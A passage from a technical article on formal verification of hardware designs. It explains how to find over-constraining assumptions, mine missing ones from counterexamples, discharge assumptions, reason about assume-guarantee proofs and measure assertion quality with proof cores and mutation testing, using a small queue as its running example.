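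Search depth mattered most in the paper's case study, a processor's branch prediction unit. An earlier team had considered the unit finished, with 141 assertions and 40 constraints, and had accepted a search depth of 15 cycles after studying the design and consulting the designers. The shortest runs that reached the sign-off team's generated covers showed that 15 cycles was too few. The sign-off team searched deeper using other engines and simplified models, and 33 of the 141 assertions failed between cycles 16 and 20. These searches revealed four RTL bugs, all of which caused incorrect branch predictions.

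The reachability comparison covered 1,110 points, and the paper reports that it found no over-constraint. If that is right, it shows only that the 40 constraints did not make any of those points unreachable. A statement-level comparison of the faulty queue under A1 would also find no over-constraint.

The comparison also needs enough depth, because an engineer who counts an undetermined statement as dead may waste time looking for an assumption that doesn't exist.

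### Halving the set of constraints

When a cover is reachable without constraints but unreachable with them, the next step is to find which constraints are responsible. Reading them all is slow and unreliable. For example, A6 makes C3 unreachable by preventing any run from lasting until cycle 5, but a search for assumptions that mention `push`, `pop` or `count` would miss it.

Anshul Jain of Oski Technology, a formal verification company, published a method on Verification Academy for finding the constraints that make a cover unreachable. Siemens' *How Good Properties Can be Over-constrained and How to Fix It* summarises it. The engineer splits the constraints into two halves and runs the tool with only one half. If the cover is still unreachable, that half contains the problem. If the cover is reachable, the engineer tries the other half. Repeating this on smaller and smaller groups leaves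 a "minimum failing subset", a set of constraints that makes the cover unreachable only when all of them are present.

Siemens says that finding one culprit among 1,000 constraints by repeated halving takes 15 runs in the worst case, but it gives no derivation. Getting from 1,000 constraints to one takes ten halvings, since log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97. An engineer who tests one half each time and infers the result for the other needs ten runs. One who also tests the second half whenever the first doesn't contain the culprit needs up to 20. If the culprit is equally likely to be in either half, this second procedure averages 1.5 runs per halving, or 15 in total. Siemens's figure may therefore be an average rather than a worst case. All three figures are far below 1,000.

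### When the culprits are in different halves

If half of the assumptions cause no problem on their own, the engineer can conclude that the fault is in the other half only if a single assumption is responsible. Suppose the repaired queue has assumptions 1 to 8. Number 2 is D1, which requires a pop in the cycle after a push into a full queue, and number 7 is D2, which forbids a pop in that cycle. The other six are harmless. C3 is unreachable under all eight assumptions but reachable under either half alone. A run with only 1 to 4 would lead the engineer to suspect 5 to 8, and a run with only 5 to 8 would lead the engineer to suspect 1 to 4.

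Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, calls this interference. He was looking for the change that had broken a program, and his prototype found one responsible change among 178,000 changed lines in the debugger GDB. When both halves come out clean, his algorithm searches each half while keeping the other half in force. On the queue, the search goes as follows:

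| Run | Assumptions in force | C3 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | reached | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | reached | the culprits are in both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | unreachable | |
| 4 | 1 and 5 to 8 | reached | |
| 5 | 2 and 5 to 8 | unreachable | 2 is a culprit |
| 6 | 5, 6 and 1 to 4 | reached | |
| 7 | 7, 8 and 1 to 4 | unreachable | |
| 8 | 7 and 1 to 4 | unreachable | 7 is a culprit |

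Zeller guarantees a minimal result only if the failure has a single cause, though that cause may consist of several changes. If assumption 1 conflicts with 6, and 2 separately conflicts with 5, the two searches return 1 and 5, which don't conflict with each other. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain algorithm, published in 2004, avoids this mistake. After searching one half, it keeps only the assumptions it identified there while it searches the other. In this example, it would find 1, then test 5 and 6 with only 1 in force and correctly choose 6.

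*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) proves that the algorithm returns a minimal set for any monotone property, meaning one that a set keeps when it gains members. "These assumptions make C3 unreachable" is monotone because adding assumptions can only remove runs. The definition also requires that the property not hold for the empty set, so the engineer must first confirm that C3 is reachable without any constraints. In an example from Cadence, the cover is unreachable even then because the design ties an acknowledge signal to 0. The cover fails whichever constraint the engineer removes, so the fault must be in the design or the cover.

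The proof applies only if every run gives a definite answer. A formal tool may not give one, since removing assumptions makes the search larger. Zeller had the same problem with combinations of changes that would not compile. His extended algorithm splits the set into more and smaller groups, so each test stays closer to a combination known to give an answer. For assumptions, this means removing only a few at a time.

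The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of culprits, but only slowly with the total number of assumptions. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026), which uses QuickXplain to find contradictions in sets of statements, gives the number of checks as proportional to k log N for k culprits among N items. It also gives a lower limit on the number of checks any method needs. With 1,000 assumptions there are 499,500 possible pairs, and each run has only a yes-or-no result, so if any pair could be responsible, finding it takes at least 19 runs in the worst case.

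Each of these searches returns one cause, but there may be others. If A1 and A2 are both in force, each blocks C2 on its own. The search returns only one of them, and C2 is still unreachable after the engineer corrects that assumption. *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* compares reporting one cause to pointing at a single hole to explain why a sieve doesn't hold water. The engineer has to rerun the cover after each correction until it succeeds.

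### Reading the assumptions from the proof

Many solvers can help find the responsible assumptions by listing the parts of the formula they used to prove that no run reaches the cover. This list is called the unsatisfiable core. For C3 with D1 and D2, the core must include parts of both assumptions, because removing either one makes the cover reachable. Siemens' *What are Vacuous Proofs, Why They Are Bad* recommends halving only for tools that can't produce this list. For tools that can, a single tool run can replace the eight in the table.

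The list may be longer than necessary, however, because a solver doesn't necessarily find the shortest proof. Cohen, Gordon and colleagues measured the excess at Intel in *Designers Work Less with Quality Formal Equivalence Checking*. They were proving properties of four microprocessor blocks and wanted to know which assumptions each proof needed, since someone would have to verify those next. Each block had between 50 and 86 properties, and without reduction the proofs for a block used between about 10,000 and 31,000 assumptions in total. The cores contained about a fifth as many.

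Cohen and colleagues then removed the remaining assumptions one at a time, restoring an assumption only if the proof failed without it. This cut the total number of assumptions to about a twentieth but took up to 40 hours, while reading the cores took a fraction of that time. They recommend the full procedure for the early, smaller proofs, where it is practical.

A solver that minimises its own core minimises the number of clauses, the small logical conditions into which the tool translates everything, rather than the number of assumptions. One assumption may produce many clauses, so a core with few clauses can involve five assumptions while a larger core involves only one.

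Cores are also available for proven assertions. Berryhill and Veneris, in *Chasing Minimal Inductive Validity Cores in Hardware Model Checking*, study them for full proofs as a way to tell whether a property passes for the right reasons. On the faulty queue with A1, every core for P2 must contain A1, because P2 fails without it. On the repaired queue with A1, the proof can rely on the RTL's check for a full queue or on the assumption that nobody pushes into one. If A1 appears in that core, this particular proof used it, but P2 would hold without it.

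### Removing each assumption in turn

To find out which results depend on an assumption, the engineer removes it and reruns the proofs. Suppose the faulty queue has three assumptions: A1 (no push into a full queue), A4 (no push and pop together) and F1 (pops never stop). The tool proves P1, P2, P4 and L1, the liveness assertion that a full queue eventually releases a word.

| Assumption removed | P1 | P2 | P4 | L1 |
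|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | proven | proven | proven | proven |
| A1 | fails | fails | proven | fails |
| A4 | proven | proven | proven | proven |
| F1 | proven | proven | proven | fails |

Three of the four results depend on A1. L1 fails without it because eight pushes return the counter to 0, and the receiver can then request words only when the queue appears empty. The failures show which results would no longer be guaranteed if the real sender violated A1, but not whether it does.

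P4 concerns a simultaneous push and pop on a full queue. Its trigger can't occur in any row because A1 and A4 each forbid it, so P4 appears to depend on no assumption. P4 would be proven in all four rows even for the incorrectly repaired queue, which drops a push even when a pop makes room, and would fail only with both assumptions removed. The engineer can catch this by recording the trigger covers alongside the proofs, and by leaving an assumption out when removing it changes nothing, as Cohen and colleagues did. P4 then fails when the second of A1 and A4 is removed, so the order of removal determines which one appears responsible.

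Removing an assumption can also prevent a proof from finishing even though the property still holds. This happens to the induction proof of P2 when A1 is removed and only A2 remains. The record should therefore distinguish a counterexample from an inconclusive result, because an inconclusive result may mean only that the assumption was helping the solver.

For the branch prediction unit, removing each of 40 constraints in turn and repeating 141 proofs each time would take 5,640 proofs. The cores reduce this number. A property can still be proved without the assumptions outside its proof's core, so the engineer only has to test the ones inside.

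Another approach is to start with no assumptions and add them only in response to counterexamples. Intel's equivalence checks used to work this way. After each failure, the procedure added up to 20 assumptions that the counterexample violated, then tried again. On 22 randomly chosen blocks, Cohen and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which starts from the core. Their method kept between 2% and 100% as many assumptions as the older one, with a median of just over half, and took a similar amount of time.

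The engineer can use the resulting record to see which proofs to repeat when an assumption turns out to be false. Cohen and colleagues recall an Intel processor whose first silicon was dead because an engineer missed a failed assumption and did not make sure that all the assumptions in use were verified.

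## Reviewing an assumption and proving it elsewhere

Engineers add many assumptions after seeing a counterexample they consider unrealistic. When the tool reports that P2 fails after five pushes, for example, the engineer has to decide whether the design is wrong, the assertion is wrong or an assumption is missing. Keng and colleagues cite an industry report that missing assumptions can cause up to 50% of formal failures. An engineer who often finds missing assumptions may come to expect one behind every counterexample, including those that show a real fault.

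### Reading a counterexample against the specification

The engineer should first confirm that the run starts in a state the real circuit can be in, because a missing initial value can produce a failure that couldn't happen on a real chip. Reading forward from there, the engineer should then find the first cycle in which either the inputs or the design departs from the specification. If the inputs depart first, an assumption is missing, and if the design departs first, it has a fault. If the assertion fails although both have followed the specification, the assertion checks for something the specification doesn't require.

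In the five-push run, the inputs follow the specification throughout. The specification allows the fifth push and requires the queue to drop the word, but the queue counts it. P2's limit follows from the stated capacity of four words, so the fault is in the design.

Small changes to the specification or the assertion give the other two verdicts:

| Assertion | Rule in the specification | First departure | Verdict |
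|---|---|---|---|
| `count <= 4` | The queue drops a push when full | The queue accepts the fifth word | design fault |
| `count <= 4` | The sender must not push when full | The sender pushes in cycle 4 | missing assumption |
| `count < 4` | The queue holds four words | none before the failure in cycle 4 | wrong assertion |

The first two rows differ only in the specification, so an engineer cannot tell from the counterexample alone whether the design is faulty or an assumption is missing. If the specification has no rule for the case, the people responsible for the two blocks have to agree on one before anybody changes the RTL or the constraints.

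It is easy to forget that the assertion itself may be wrong. A note in the tool instructions of OpenSecura, an open-source hardware project, lists an RTL bug and a missing input assumption as possible causes of a counterexample, but not a wrong assertion. A counterexample can also have two causes, such as an illegal input in cycle 2 and a design fault in cycle 6. The engineer should therefore correct the earlier one first and run the proof again.

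### Generating candidates from the failing run

In *Automated Debugging of Missing Input Constraints in a Formal Verification Environment* (2012), Keng and Veneris described a method for automating the search for a missing assumption. It starts by identifying which inputs in the counterexample were needed for the failure.

Let S be the initial state, T the design's behaviour over the length of the run, and P the requirement that the assertion hold. A set U of input values from the counterexample is enough to cause the failure if S ∧ T ∧ P ∧ U has no solution. The tool finds all the minimal sets of this kind, U₀ to Uₖ, and combines them:

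F = U₀ ∨ U₁ ∨ … ∨ Uₖ

It then fills in templates to produce candidate assumptions: an input is always 0, an input holds its value, or a bus has exactly one bit set. It keeps a candidate A only if F ∧ A has no solution, so A excludes every way these inputs caused the failure.

For P2 and the five-push run, there is one minimal set. With reset inactive throughout, `push` must be 1 in cycles 0 to 4 and `pop` must be 0 in cycles 1 to 4. The value of `pop` in cycle 0 doesn't matter, because the queue ignores a pop when it is empty. Here is how some candidates fare (the last template comes from the group's later work):

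| Candidate assumption | Filter | Effect on the faulty queue |
|---|---|---|
| `push` is always 1 | discards it | P2 still fails |
| `pop` is always 0 | discards it | P2 still fails |
| `push` is always 0 | keeps it | P2 passes; the queue stays empty |
| `pop` is always 1 | keeps it | P2 passes; the count never exceeds 1 |
| `push` is never 1 in two consecutive cycles | keeps it | P2 fails later, in cycle 9 |

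The filter works only on the given counterexample, so it can keep a candidate that merely delays the failure. The two candidates that make P2 pass also prevent the queue from filling. The method would not suggest A1 itself, because its templates use only inputs and A1 refers to `count`. Since no assumption is missing here, any suggestion would be wrong.

Keng and Veneris tested the method on seven failing assertions from three open-source designs: a memory controller called `hpdmc`, a serial interface called `spi` and a controller for DDR2 memory. The filter reduced the average number of candidates from 166 to 24. It was about 33 times faster on average than giving each candidate to a formal tool. They then ran the formal tool on the remaining candidates to see which ones made the assertion pass:

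| Design | Candidates after filtering | Non-vacuous pass | Vacuous pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hpdmc` (3 assertions) | 79 | 15 | 8 |
| `spi` (2 assertions) | 50 | 1 | 18 |
| DDR2 controller (2 assertions) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 169 | 16 | 26 |

Of the 42 candidates that made a failing assertion pass, 26 did so vacuously. Engineers should therefore at least check such suggestions for vacuity.

Keng and Veneris present the candidate assumptions as hints, and one of their `spi` examples shows why. The assertion checks that an internal queue raises its `empty` flag correctly. It fails because the environment can write before the design has acknowledged the current operation, which it is not supposed to do. The rule against this depends on an output, and the templates don't include outputs, so the method produced `!we_i`, which forbids writing altogether. Adopting that assumption literally would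 mean verifying a queue that is never written to, but an engineer who treats it as a hint will look up the rules for writing and find the real one.

For an `hpdmc` assertion about the delay after a read, the method suggested two contradictory assumptions, that a certain data bit is always 1 and that it is always 0. Each prevents a timing register from changing, so the useful conclusion is that the register should stay constant while the tool checks the delay.

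The cause of failure was less clear for the DDR2 controller. One of its failing assertions allows at most four commands that activate a row of memory within a set time. An earlier study of the controller left open whether this assertion failed because of a design error or because a model of an adjacent block was missing. Keng and Veneris nevertheless counted every failing assertion as a missing assumption, so their experiment can't show how often the method would suggest an assumption when the design is at fault.

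### Using several counterexamples

*Efficient Debugging in a Formal Verification Environment*, which describes a diagnosis tool for designs at Intel, argues that a single counterexample gives too little information because it is only one of many runs that violate the property. The Toronto group addressed this problem in later papers. In *Debugging Missing Assumptions in a Formal Verification Environment*, Keng, Qin and colleagues find a smallest set of input values whose removal would let the assertion hold. They then force those inputs to the opposite values and use the formal tool to find another failure. A candidate assumption must exclude every failure found so far.

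A new counterexample may give the engineer little new information. On the faulty queue, the tool could force `push` to 0 in cycle 0 and get the same five pushes one cycle later. The two runs are distinct under the definition because they fail through different input values. Keng and colleagues report this kind of shift for assertions in two processor designs, where extra counterexamples removed no candidates. But for one DDR2 assertion, five counterexamples reduced the candidates from 15 to 2.

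Using ten counterexamples shortened the lists by 38% on average. The full experiment covered 28 failing assertions from nine designs, and the method returned a median of 10 assumptions per assertion. The mean was 28, but one assertion accounted for much of that, with 333 assumptions. An engineer can read ten suggestions in a few minutes, but the study measured the length of the lists, not whether they contained the right assumption.

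For one assertion in a USB design, five counterexamples reduced the list of candidate assumptions from 22 to none. An empty list may mean that the real rule is too complex for the templates, that two assumptions are missing and neither excludes all the failures on its own, or that the design is wrong.

Plassan, Morin-Allory and Borrione take a similar approach, called CExtract, in *Extraction of missing formal assumptions in under-constrained designs* (2017). CExtract generates several counterexamples for the same property, mines possible constraints from them and filters the results. The method in the journal version, *Mining Missing Assumptions from Counter-Examples* (2019), also returns a small number of assumptions for the user to review.

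The review is necessary because excluding a failure is no evidence that an assumption is true. The candidate "`push` is always 0" excludes every run in which the queue could overflow, but only because it is too strong. More counterexamples would not reveal this, since they can only show that an assumption is too weak. A candidate becomes an assumption only when someone finds the rule that requires the environment to obey it.

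In *Leveraging Piecewise Composition to Infer Environment Constraints for Hardware Designs* (2025), Ryan and Sturton add an automatic search for evidence against each candidate constraint. Their tool explores paths through the RTL with symbols in place of input values. When a path violates the property, the tool generates a candidate constraint that rules out the path's input conditions, then simulates the real environment to check whether those conditions occur. If they do, the design has a bug. Otherwise, the tool keeps the constraint and looks for another violating path.

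Ryan and Sturton tried this on the instruction decoder of Ibex, a processor core in the open-source chip OpenTitan. The tool found 12 constraints, in four to six seconds each, and these were enough to prove the chosen property. When they inserted two bugs, the generated constraints were violated in simulation, which exposed both bugs. This is a preliminary result on one module, and the method depends on which behaviors the simulation covers. If the simulated sender never pushed into a full queue, the tool would find no evidence against a constraint forbidding such a push and would keep it.

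### Discharging an assumption

After finding the rule, the engineer still has to show that the real environment follows it. In the version of the queue whose specification forbids the sender to push when the queue is full, A1 is legitimate, and the engineer can discharge it by proof, simulation or reference to an interface standard.

For a proof, the engineer changes `assume` to `assert` and checks the statement on the sender. A sender that pushes only when it has a word waiting and `count != 4` passes this check regardless of how the queue behaves. Proof gives the strongest result of the three methods because it covers every run the sender can make under its own assumptions. Those assumptions need checking too. If the sender's proof covers only 20 cycles, the queue's proof also holds for only 20 cycles, even if the tool reported it as a full proof.

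The wiring between the blocks can also invalidate the result. If the layout team puts a register on the `push` wire, each push reaches the queue one cycle late. When the count is 3 and one push is arriving, the sender can still read a count of 3 and issue another push, which arrives after the count has risen to 4. The assertion on the sender's port still holds, but A1 is false at the queue's port. Engineers should therefore check the assumption on the signals that enter the queue, with the wiring included, and repeat the proof for every other sender that uses the queue.

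Some assumptions concern a register in the design and can be proved from the design's own logic. *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* gives an example with a four-bit register that always holds 1, 2, 4 or 8. The original circuit outputs 15 for any other value, while the optimised circuit outputs the register unchanged. A combinational equivalence checker, which ignores how the register gets its value, needs a constraint that exactly one bit is set. A model checker can prove this from the logic that writes the register, although the proof doesn't cover the cycles before the first write.

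If the larger system is too big for a proof, the engineer can run the assumption as a checker in simulation. *Marrying Simulation and Formal Made Easier* notes that properties written for formal tools also work in simulation, so nobody has to translate them. A violation is strong evidence that the assumption is over-constrained, because the simulated sender did something the assumption excludes. The engineer then only needs to confirm that the test was legal.

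The absence of a violation is much weaker evidence. According to the SystemVerilog manual's text on assumptions, available online as *17.13.2 假设语句* (2020), tools must report an assumption that fails in simulation but need not report successes. The log therefore looks the same whether the sender stopped at a full queue a thousand times or the queue never filled. A cover for "the queue is full and the sender has a word waiting" would distinguish these cases. Simulation can't refute a liveness assumption such as F1, because every test is finite.

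The third option is to trace the assumption to a clause of an interface standard. This is often the only option when another company will build the neighbouring block or when the block hasn't been written yet. The engineer must check which side of the interface the clause binds. The DDR2 rule about four activation commands binds the controller, so it is an assertion in a proof about the controller and an assumption in a proof about the memory. Tracing an assumption to a clause shows that the neighbouring block is required to satisfy it, but doesn't prove that the block does. The engineer may also mistranslate the clause, for example by measuring a time limit from the end of a command when the standard specifies the start.

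### When two blocks rely on each other

Turning each assumption into an assertion on the neighbour can lead back to the starting point. Suppose the sender and the queue exchange two signals. The sender raises `valid` when it offers a word, and the queue raises `ready` when it can accept one. Both signals start at 0, and each designer has decided to wait for the other side:

```systemverilog
// in the sender
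always @(posedge clk) valid <= ready;

// in the queue
always @(posedge clk) ready <= valid;
```

The sender's engineer assumes that `ready` eventually rises and proves that `valid` eventually rises. The queue's engineer assumes that `valid` eventually rises and proves that `ready` does. Both proofs are correct, and each assumption appears as a proven assertion on the other block. In the complete system, both signals stay at 0 forever, so no word is transferred.

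Proofs like this, in which each block relies on properties that other blocks guarantee, are called assume-guarantee proofs. They can be sound even when circular. On the same RTL, the sender's engineer could assume that `ready` is never 1 and prove that `valid` is never 1, while the queue's engineer assumes the second property and proves the first. Both conclusions are true of the complete system, because both signals are 0 in cycle 0 and each is 0 in the next cycle because the other is 0 in the current one.

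This argument works because it can proceed one cycle at a time. Two mutually dependent safety guarantees, V for the sender and R for the queue, both hold in the combined system if

- V holds in each cycle t provided that R held in all cycles before t, and
- R holds in each cycle t provided that V held in all cycles up to and including t.

The first condition requires V to hold in cycle 0 without assuming R. V in cycle 0 then implies R in cycle 0, the two together imply V in cycle 1, and so on. At least one of the guarantees must rely only on earlier cycles.

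If both proofs rely on the current cycle, the argument can fail. For example, direct connections could replace the registers, with `assign valid = ready` in the sender and `assign ready = valid` in the queue. Each block still passes its proof that its output is never 1 if its input is never 1, but the connected circuit can have both signals at 1 from the start. An ordinary `assume` doesn't reveal this, because each block's failure violates the other's assumption in the same cycle, and a failure in the same cycle as the first violation of an assumption doesn't count as a counterexample.

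The engineer can test the stricter condition by removing the assumption and recording whether the neighbour has broken its promise in an earlier cycle:

```systemverilog
reg broken = 0;
always @(posedge clk) if (ready) broken <= 1;

G1: assert property (@(posedge clk) broken || !valid);
```

The register `broken` rises one cycle after the first violation, so `valid` must still be 0 in the cycle of the violation. G1 passes for the sender with a register and fails for the sender with a direct connection. Only one of the two blocks needs this stricter check.

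Liveness guarantees have no such starting point, because "eventually" doesn't specify a cycle in which either side must act. Replacing "eventually" with deadlines shows the deadlock. If the sender assumes that `ready` rises by cycle n, it can guarantee `valid` by cycle n + 1 at the earliest. The queue can then guarantee `ready` only by cycle n + 2, which is later than the sender assumed, whatever the value of n.

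The designers can remove the circular dependence by requiring the sender to raise `valid` without waiting for `ready`. The proof of the sender's guarantee then needs no assumption about the queue, and the proof of the queue can use that guarantee. Where the dependence is harder to remove, *Liveness Assume-Guarantee Proof Schema*, by Sharma and Narisetty of Qualcomm, proposes a mathematical scheme for problems such as deadlock and starvation. They remark that even formal experts have paid relatively little attention to liveness.

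### A record for each assumption

A short record for each assumption lets a reviewer check these points without reconstructing the history. It gives the source of the assumption, the signals it restricts, the proofs that depend on it (which the engineer can find by removing it and rerunning them), the way somebody discharged it, and an owner who must check it again when either block changes. Here is the record for A1, under the original specification:

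| Field | Entry for A1 |
|---|---|
| Statement | `!(push && count == 4)` in every cycle |
| Source | The five-push counterexample to P2. No clause of the specification supports it |
| Signals restricted | `push`, whenever `count` is 4, including when a pop makes room |
| Proofs that depend on it | P1, P2 and P3 on the faulty queue; also L1 when F1 is in force |
| How discharged | Not discharged |
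| Owner | The engineer verifying the queue |
| Decision | Rejected. The specification allows a push when the queue is full and says what the queue must do |

The source field is already a reason to suspect A1, because a counterexample doesn't justify an assumption, even if it explains why somebody wanted one. A1 also rules out more than the counterexample, since it forbids pushes that come with a pop.

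Proving that one sender obeys A1 wouldn't change the decision, because another sender may push when the queue is full. To keep A1, the team would have to change the specification and then prove that every sender obeys A1.

The team removes A1, and the designer adds the missing check for a full queue. P1, P2 and P3 then pass with free inputs.

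## Testing whether proven assertions would catch a fault

P1 and P2 now pass on the repaired queue with free inputs. They would also pass on a queue that ignored every push, and the vacuity and over-constraint checks on the repaired queue do not reveal this weakness. The engineer still needs to know whether the assertions would fail on a faulty design.

Engineers can test directly whether proven assertions would catch a fault by deliberately breaking the design and rerunning the proofs, a method known as mutation testing. This takes many proofs, so they often begin with two measures that need less computation. The cone of influence shows which logic could affect an assertion, and the proof core shows which logic the proof used.

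### The cone of influence and the proof core

An assertion's cone of influence is all the logic that can affect the assertion. A tool finds it by starting from the signals the assertion mentions and tracing the wiring backwards through gates and registers to the inputs. Cadence's patent *Formal verification coverage metrics for circuit design properties* defines the proof core as a portion of this cone that is sufficient to prove the property. Proof core coverage is the share of the design that lies in the proof core of at least one proven assertion.

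P1 and P2 both mention `count`, and every line of the queue's RTL can affect `count`, so the two assertions have the same cone, but their cores can differ. P1 requires a push without a pop to leave a full queue at 4. To prove this, the tool needs the check for full, which stops the push, and the fact that nothing leaves the queue without a pop. The check for empty is also in the cone, but P1 holds whatever the queue does at a count of 0, so its proof can leave that check out. P2's proof needs the check for empty because without it a pop could take the count from 0 to 7.

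*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an assertion that at most one bit of a signal B is high. If B comes from a decoder that can raise only one bit at a time, the proof needs only the decoder, even though much of the chip may feed the decoder and so belong to the cone.

The cone is most useful for finding logic that no assertion can check. The queue's storage, for example, is outside the cones of P1 and P2, so a queue that released the newest word first would pass both. Finding logic inside a cone is much weaker evidence that an assertion checks it. Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi call the cone a rough measure that is generally not useful for final sign-off (*How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*). Coverage percentages can also mislead. *From Indiscriminate to Targeted* (2026) points out that JasperGold, Cadence's formal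 tool, computes its coverage figures relative to the cone of the assertions it receives. Two sets of assertions can therefore have different denominators, and a set that touches only one small module may score higher than one that checks most of the chip.

Proof core coverage is stricter, but it can still overstate what the assertions check. Suppose the designer wrote `do_push = push && count < 3`, so that the queue never fills. P1 then passes vacuously, but the counter's logic still enters the core because the tool needs it to prove that the trigger never occurs. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, describe this kind of inflation in generated assertions. On one serial interface, 72 of 245 assertions were vacuous and the reported formal coverage was 85.87%. They attribute this high figure mainly to the vacuous assertions, but don't give the coverage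 without them.

A proof can also depend on a line without checking everything the line does. On the repaired queue, P2 would fail if any line that sets `count`, `do_push` or `do_pop` produced arbitrary values. All these lines are therefore in P2's core, and proof core coverage of the counter is 100%. But the proof uses the push logic only to show that the count does not go too high, so P2 would still hold if pushes did nothing.

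In *Fast Track Formal Verification Signoff*, Munishwar, Chen and colleagues found the same gap in a real design at Qualcomm. Three proven assertions about a queue checked its full flag, its empty flag, and that the count stayed the same without a push or a pop. Proof core coverage was 100%, but 15 inserted faults went undetected. No assertion checked how the count should change. Two more assertions caught every inserted fault in that part of the code.

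### Four mutants of the queue

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, credits Hoskote and colleagues with introducing mutation coverage to model checking. Under their definition, a specification covers an element of the design if changing that element makes the specification fail. A vacuity check instead changes the property and keeps the design the same.

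In practice, a tool makes a copy of the design with one small change and runs the assertions that passed on the original, under the same assumptions. If at least one fails, the assertions have caught, or "killed", the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives. Here are four mutants of the repaired queue, tested with P1 and P2:

| Mutant | Changed code | No assumptions | With A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for full removed | `do_push = push` | caught: P1 and P2 fail in cycle 5 | survives |
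| Check for empty removed | `do_pop = pop` | caught: P2 fails in cycle 1 | caught: P2 fails in cycle 1 |
| A push adds 2 | `count <= count + 2*do_push - do_pop` | caught: P2 fails in cycle 3 | caught: P2 fails in cycle 3 |
| Pushes ignored | `do_push = 0` | survives | survives |

The assertions catch three of the four mutants without A1 and two with A1, which forbids a push into a full queue. With A1, they still catch the mutant in which a push adds 2 to the count, because the count can jump past 4 without a push into a full queue. For example, a push takes the count from 0 to 2, a simultaneous push and pop takes it to 3, and another push takes it to 5.

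To find out why a mutant survives, the engineer finds a situation in which the mutant and the original behave differently, then uses a cover property to check whether the assumptions allow it. For the mutant without a check for full, that situation is a push without a pop into a full queue, which C2 covers. C2 is unreachable under A1, so the mutant and the original behave identically in every legal run, and no assertion can catch the mutant until the engineer removes A1.

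The mutant that ignores pushes differs from the original at the first push, in cycle 0, and A1 allows that push. The difference occurs, but neither assertion checks it. The engineer needs another assertion:

```systemverilog
P5: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      push && !pop && count < 4 |=> count == $past(count) + 1);
```

`$past(count)` gives the count one cycle earlier. P5 fails in cycle 1 on the mutant that ignores pushes. With free inputs, P1, P2 and P5 together catch all four mutants. Under A1, they catch three, and the mutant that doesn't check for full still survives.

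An added assumption can only turn failures into passes, so it can never increase the number of mutants caught. A drop in that number is a useful warning when somebody edits the constraints. For example, A5 assumes that the count never exceeds 4. It excludes no runs of the repaired queue, so every cover still succeeds. But P1 and P2 catch none of the four mutants under A5, because the tool discards every run in which the count exceeds 4.

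### Faults that surviving mutants led to

Tusinschi's *Using Mutation Coverage for Advanced Bug Hunting and Verification Signoff* uses a queue to demonstrate an over-constraint much like A1. The slides promote a mutation tool from the vendor OneSpin, so this is a teaching example rather than a project report. An assertion about the order of the words covered 63.64% of the design. Further assertions exposed a fault in the read acknowledgement. After the fault was repaired and some liveness assertions were added, coverage reached 90.91%. All the proofs were complete, none was vacuous, and no constraints conflicted.

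Tusinschi traced the remaining 9.09% to a constraint that forced a read whenever a write arrived at a full queue. The design refused such writes one cycle too late, and the constraint hid this fault. When Tusinschi removed the constraint, two assertions failed and coverage fell back to 63.64%. After the repair, coverage reached 100% without the constraint. Tusinschi turned the constraint into an assertion and proved it.

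OneSpin's tool labels a surviving mutation "constrained" if the constraints prevent it from taking effect, and "unobserved" if it takes effect but no assertion fails. Under A1, the missing check for full would be constrained and the ignored pushes would be unobserved.

Munishwar and colleagues report that nine major inserted faults went undetected in a complete controller with 208 assertions, 100% proof core coverage and no known bugs left. The team wrote 54 more assertions and 75 more covers, and found five new RTL bugs. They say they would have signed off earlier generations of the design with such bugs still present. Some of the team work for Synopsys, which sells tools of this kind, but bugs found in a design that the team considered finished are stronger evidence than a coverage percentage.

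### Mutants that no assertion can catch

Some code changes, called equivalent mutants, do not affect the circuit's behavior. For example, replacing `count != 4` with `count < 4` in the queue's check for full changes the result only for counts of 5 to 7, which the repaired queue never reaches. Any assertion that holds for the original also holds for the mutant, so we cannot judge the quality of the assertions by whether the mutant survives.

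MCY's *Methodology*, part of the manual for an open-source mutation tool, uses an equivalence check to decide which mutants the tests should catch. MCY changes a single bit at a time and checks whether any input makes the mutant's output differ from the original's. If none does, the engineer can ignore the mutant. If the outputs can differ and the tests still pass, the tests have a gap. Because mutants that can't change the output are excluded, the engineer can aim for 100% coverage instead of an arbitrary lower target. If the tests fail on a mutant that the equivalence check finds equivalent, either the tests or the check must be wrong. YosysHQ's *Introduction to Mutation Coverage with Yosys (MCY)* calls setting up the equivalence check the most work-intensive part of a project.

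The equivalence check should use only assumptions that somebody has discharged. If it runs under A1, the mutant that doesn't check whether the queue is full passes as equivalent, and the tool drops it from the count. P1, P2 and P5 catch the other three mutants and score 100%, even though they never test how the queue handles a push when full.

A mutant can also survive because the design does more than the specification requires. In Chockler's example, every request must eventually lead to a grant, and the design answers one request with three grants in a row. The property still holds if any one grant is removed, so none of them counts as covered. Chockler proposes measuring an element's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that element makes the property fail. For each grant, the other two must be removed first, so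 its responsibility is 1/3. This measure distinguishes redundant elements from those unrelated to the property, but Chockler notes that computing it in full is intractable for all but very small systems.

Many mutants normally survive ordinary tests. *VeriBugBench* (2026) compared RTL mutants with the original designs in simulation and distinguished only 36% to 40% of the mutants on average, depending on the testbench. Simulation can't show how many of the rest were equivalent to the original and how many needed inputs that the testbench never supplied.

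### Refining assertions until they catch enough mutants

Surviving mutants can also guide the next round of assertions. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, built this into a loop in which a language model writes and revises the assertions, assumptions and helper logic. Each round tests 20 mutants and computes an effective kill rate:

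effective kill rate = killed / (total − invalid)

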